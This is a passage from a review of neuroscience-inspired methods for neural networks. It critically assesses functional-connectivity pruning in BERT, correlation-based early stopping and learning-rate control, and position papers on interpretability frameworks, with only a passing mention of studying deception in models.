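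The advantage nearly disappears in a transformer. The team removed 70% of the MLP neurons from three layers of BERT and retrained only the part that assigns news articles to topics. Accuracy was 94.6% with the functional connectivity score, 94.4% with random pruning, and 94.5% for the full model. On the standard test set of 7,600 articles, the two pruning methods differ by about 15 articles. When the team removed 90%, two simple scores based on weight size did slightly better than functional connectivity. The task evidently doesn't need most of these neurons, so it is a poor test of any method for choosing among them.

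Liu and colleagues' pruning of larger language models was a harder test because it clearly damaged the models. Choosing units by their functional networks was again only slightly better than choosing them by how much they fluctuate.

### Training by functional connectivity

Correlations can also be used to monitor a network while it learns. Developers often hold back some data for validation and stop training when the network no longer improves on it. Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, wanted to avoid holding back data. After each epoch, which is one pass through the training images, they correlated the activations of every pair of neurons. They set aside the strongest correlations needed to connect all the neurons, sorted the rest by size, and compared the sorted list with the one from the previous epoch:

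$$\mathrm{TOP}=\sum_j\big|d_j^{(t)}-d_j^{(t-1)}\big|$$

Here $d_j^{(t)}$ is the *j*-th value in the list after epoch *t*. Training stops when this distance no longer falls.

Sorting makes the measure independent of how the neurons are numbered, but it hides some changes. If one pair's correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.2 while another's rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the distance is zero.

| Images | Share of the available data held back by the validation method | Accuracy of the correlation method relative to it |
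|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half | +1.6 points |
| MNIST | A tenth | −0.7 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | Half | +0.7 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | A tenth | −1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | A tenth | +1.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | A tenth | +1.2 points |

Much of the gain may come from training on more data. On MNIST, the validation method could train on only half of the available images in one comparison and on 90% in the other. That difference alone raised accuracy at the end of training from 92.8% to 94.9%, which is more than the correlation method gained in the first row. A useful control would train on all the data and stop after a fixed number of epochs, without calculating any correlations. Some of the more elaborate distances that Wu and colleagues tried beat the validation method even in the second row, but the two most accurate took more than 20 extra epochs.

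*Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (He and Songdechakraiwut, 2025) uses the same kind of distance to control the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. The method takes smaller steps when the correlations are changing unusually fast and, at least early in training, larger steps when they are stable.

The other methods, mostly standard learning-rate schedules, made 6% to 18% more errors on CIFAR-10 than the new method with the sorted-list distance, and 10% to 15% more on CIFAR-100. The results for molecules and proteins were mixed. On a set of enzymes, an automatic method called DoG made fewer errors than every version of the new method.

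The image results are promising, but they don't isolate the effect of the correlations. The method also shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, and late in training it shrinks them further whether or not the correlations are stable. To test the effect of the correlations, He and Songdechakraiwut could give the same controller the distances from another training run, or a simpler signal such as how much the weights have changed.

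### What interpretability should borrow

Several position papers argue that neuroscience has more to offer than its ways of measuring connectivity. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) object that many studies treat finding a component with a causal effect as an explanation. They want researchers to describe what the model does, the steps it follows to do it, the basic operations those steps require, and the parts that carry out those operations.

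Their example is the recall of facts. Given "The capital of France is", a model might raise the scores of things associated with France, such as Paris and wine, and of things associated with capitals, such as Paris and Rome. When it adds these scores, Paris has the highest total. Each step could be a lookup in which one set of weights detects a pattern and another supplies the associated information. MLP layers can perform such lookups. Researchers can draw predictions from this account that they couldn't draw from an ablation alone. Skipping the middle steps is risky, because Vilas and colleagues cite work in which finding where a model seemed to store facts didn't show where to edit them.

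They also recommend severe tests, which a wrong explanation would probably fail. Researchers should ask how likely their method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent, and try the method on systems whose design they know. The microprocessor experiment is such a test. For functional connectivity, one could build a small transformer with known groups of cooperating units and check whether ICA or a correlation graph finds them.

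He and colleagues use a similar framework, with three levels taken from the neuroscientist David Marr. A cash register, for instance, performs addition (the computation) by working digit by digit and carrying the tens (the algorithm), using gears or circuits (the implementation). He and colleagues give more space to specific methods and findings than Vilas and colleagues do, and argue that interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the question of what a model's behaviour is for. To study deception, for example, researchers would need to define what counts as lying for a model before looking for the units involved.

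*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) treats neuroscience methods for interpretability as one of several ways neuroscience might contribute to AI safety. Others include training models on brain data and imitating the brain's architecture.

Functional connectivity would have a fairly small role in the frameworks of Vilas and He. Correlation among a group of units is a finding about implementation, and it can help researchers decide where to look. Neither the correlation nor a complete list of the weights describes the steps the group carries out.
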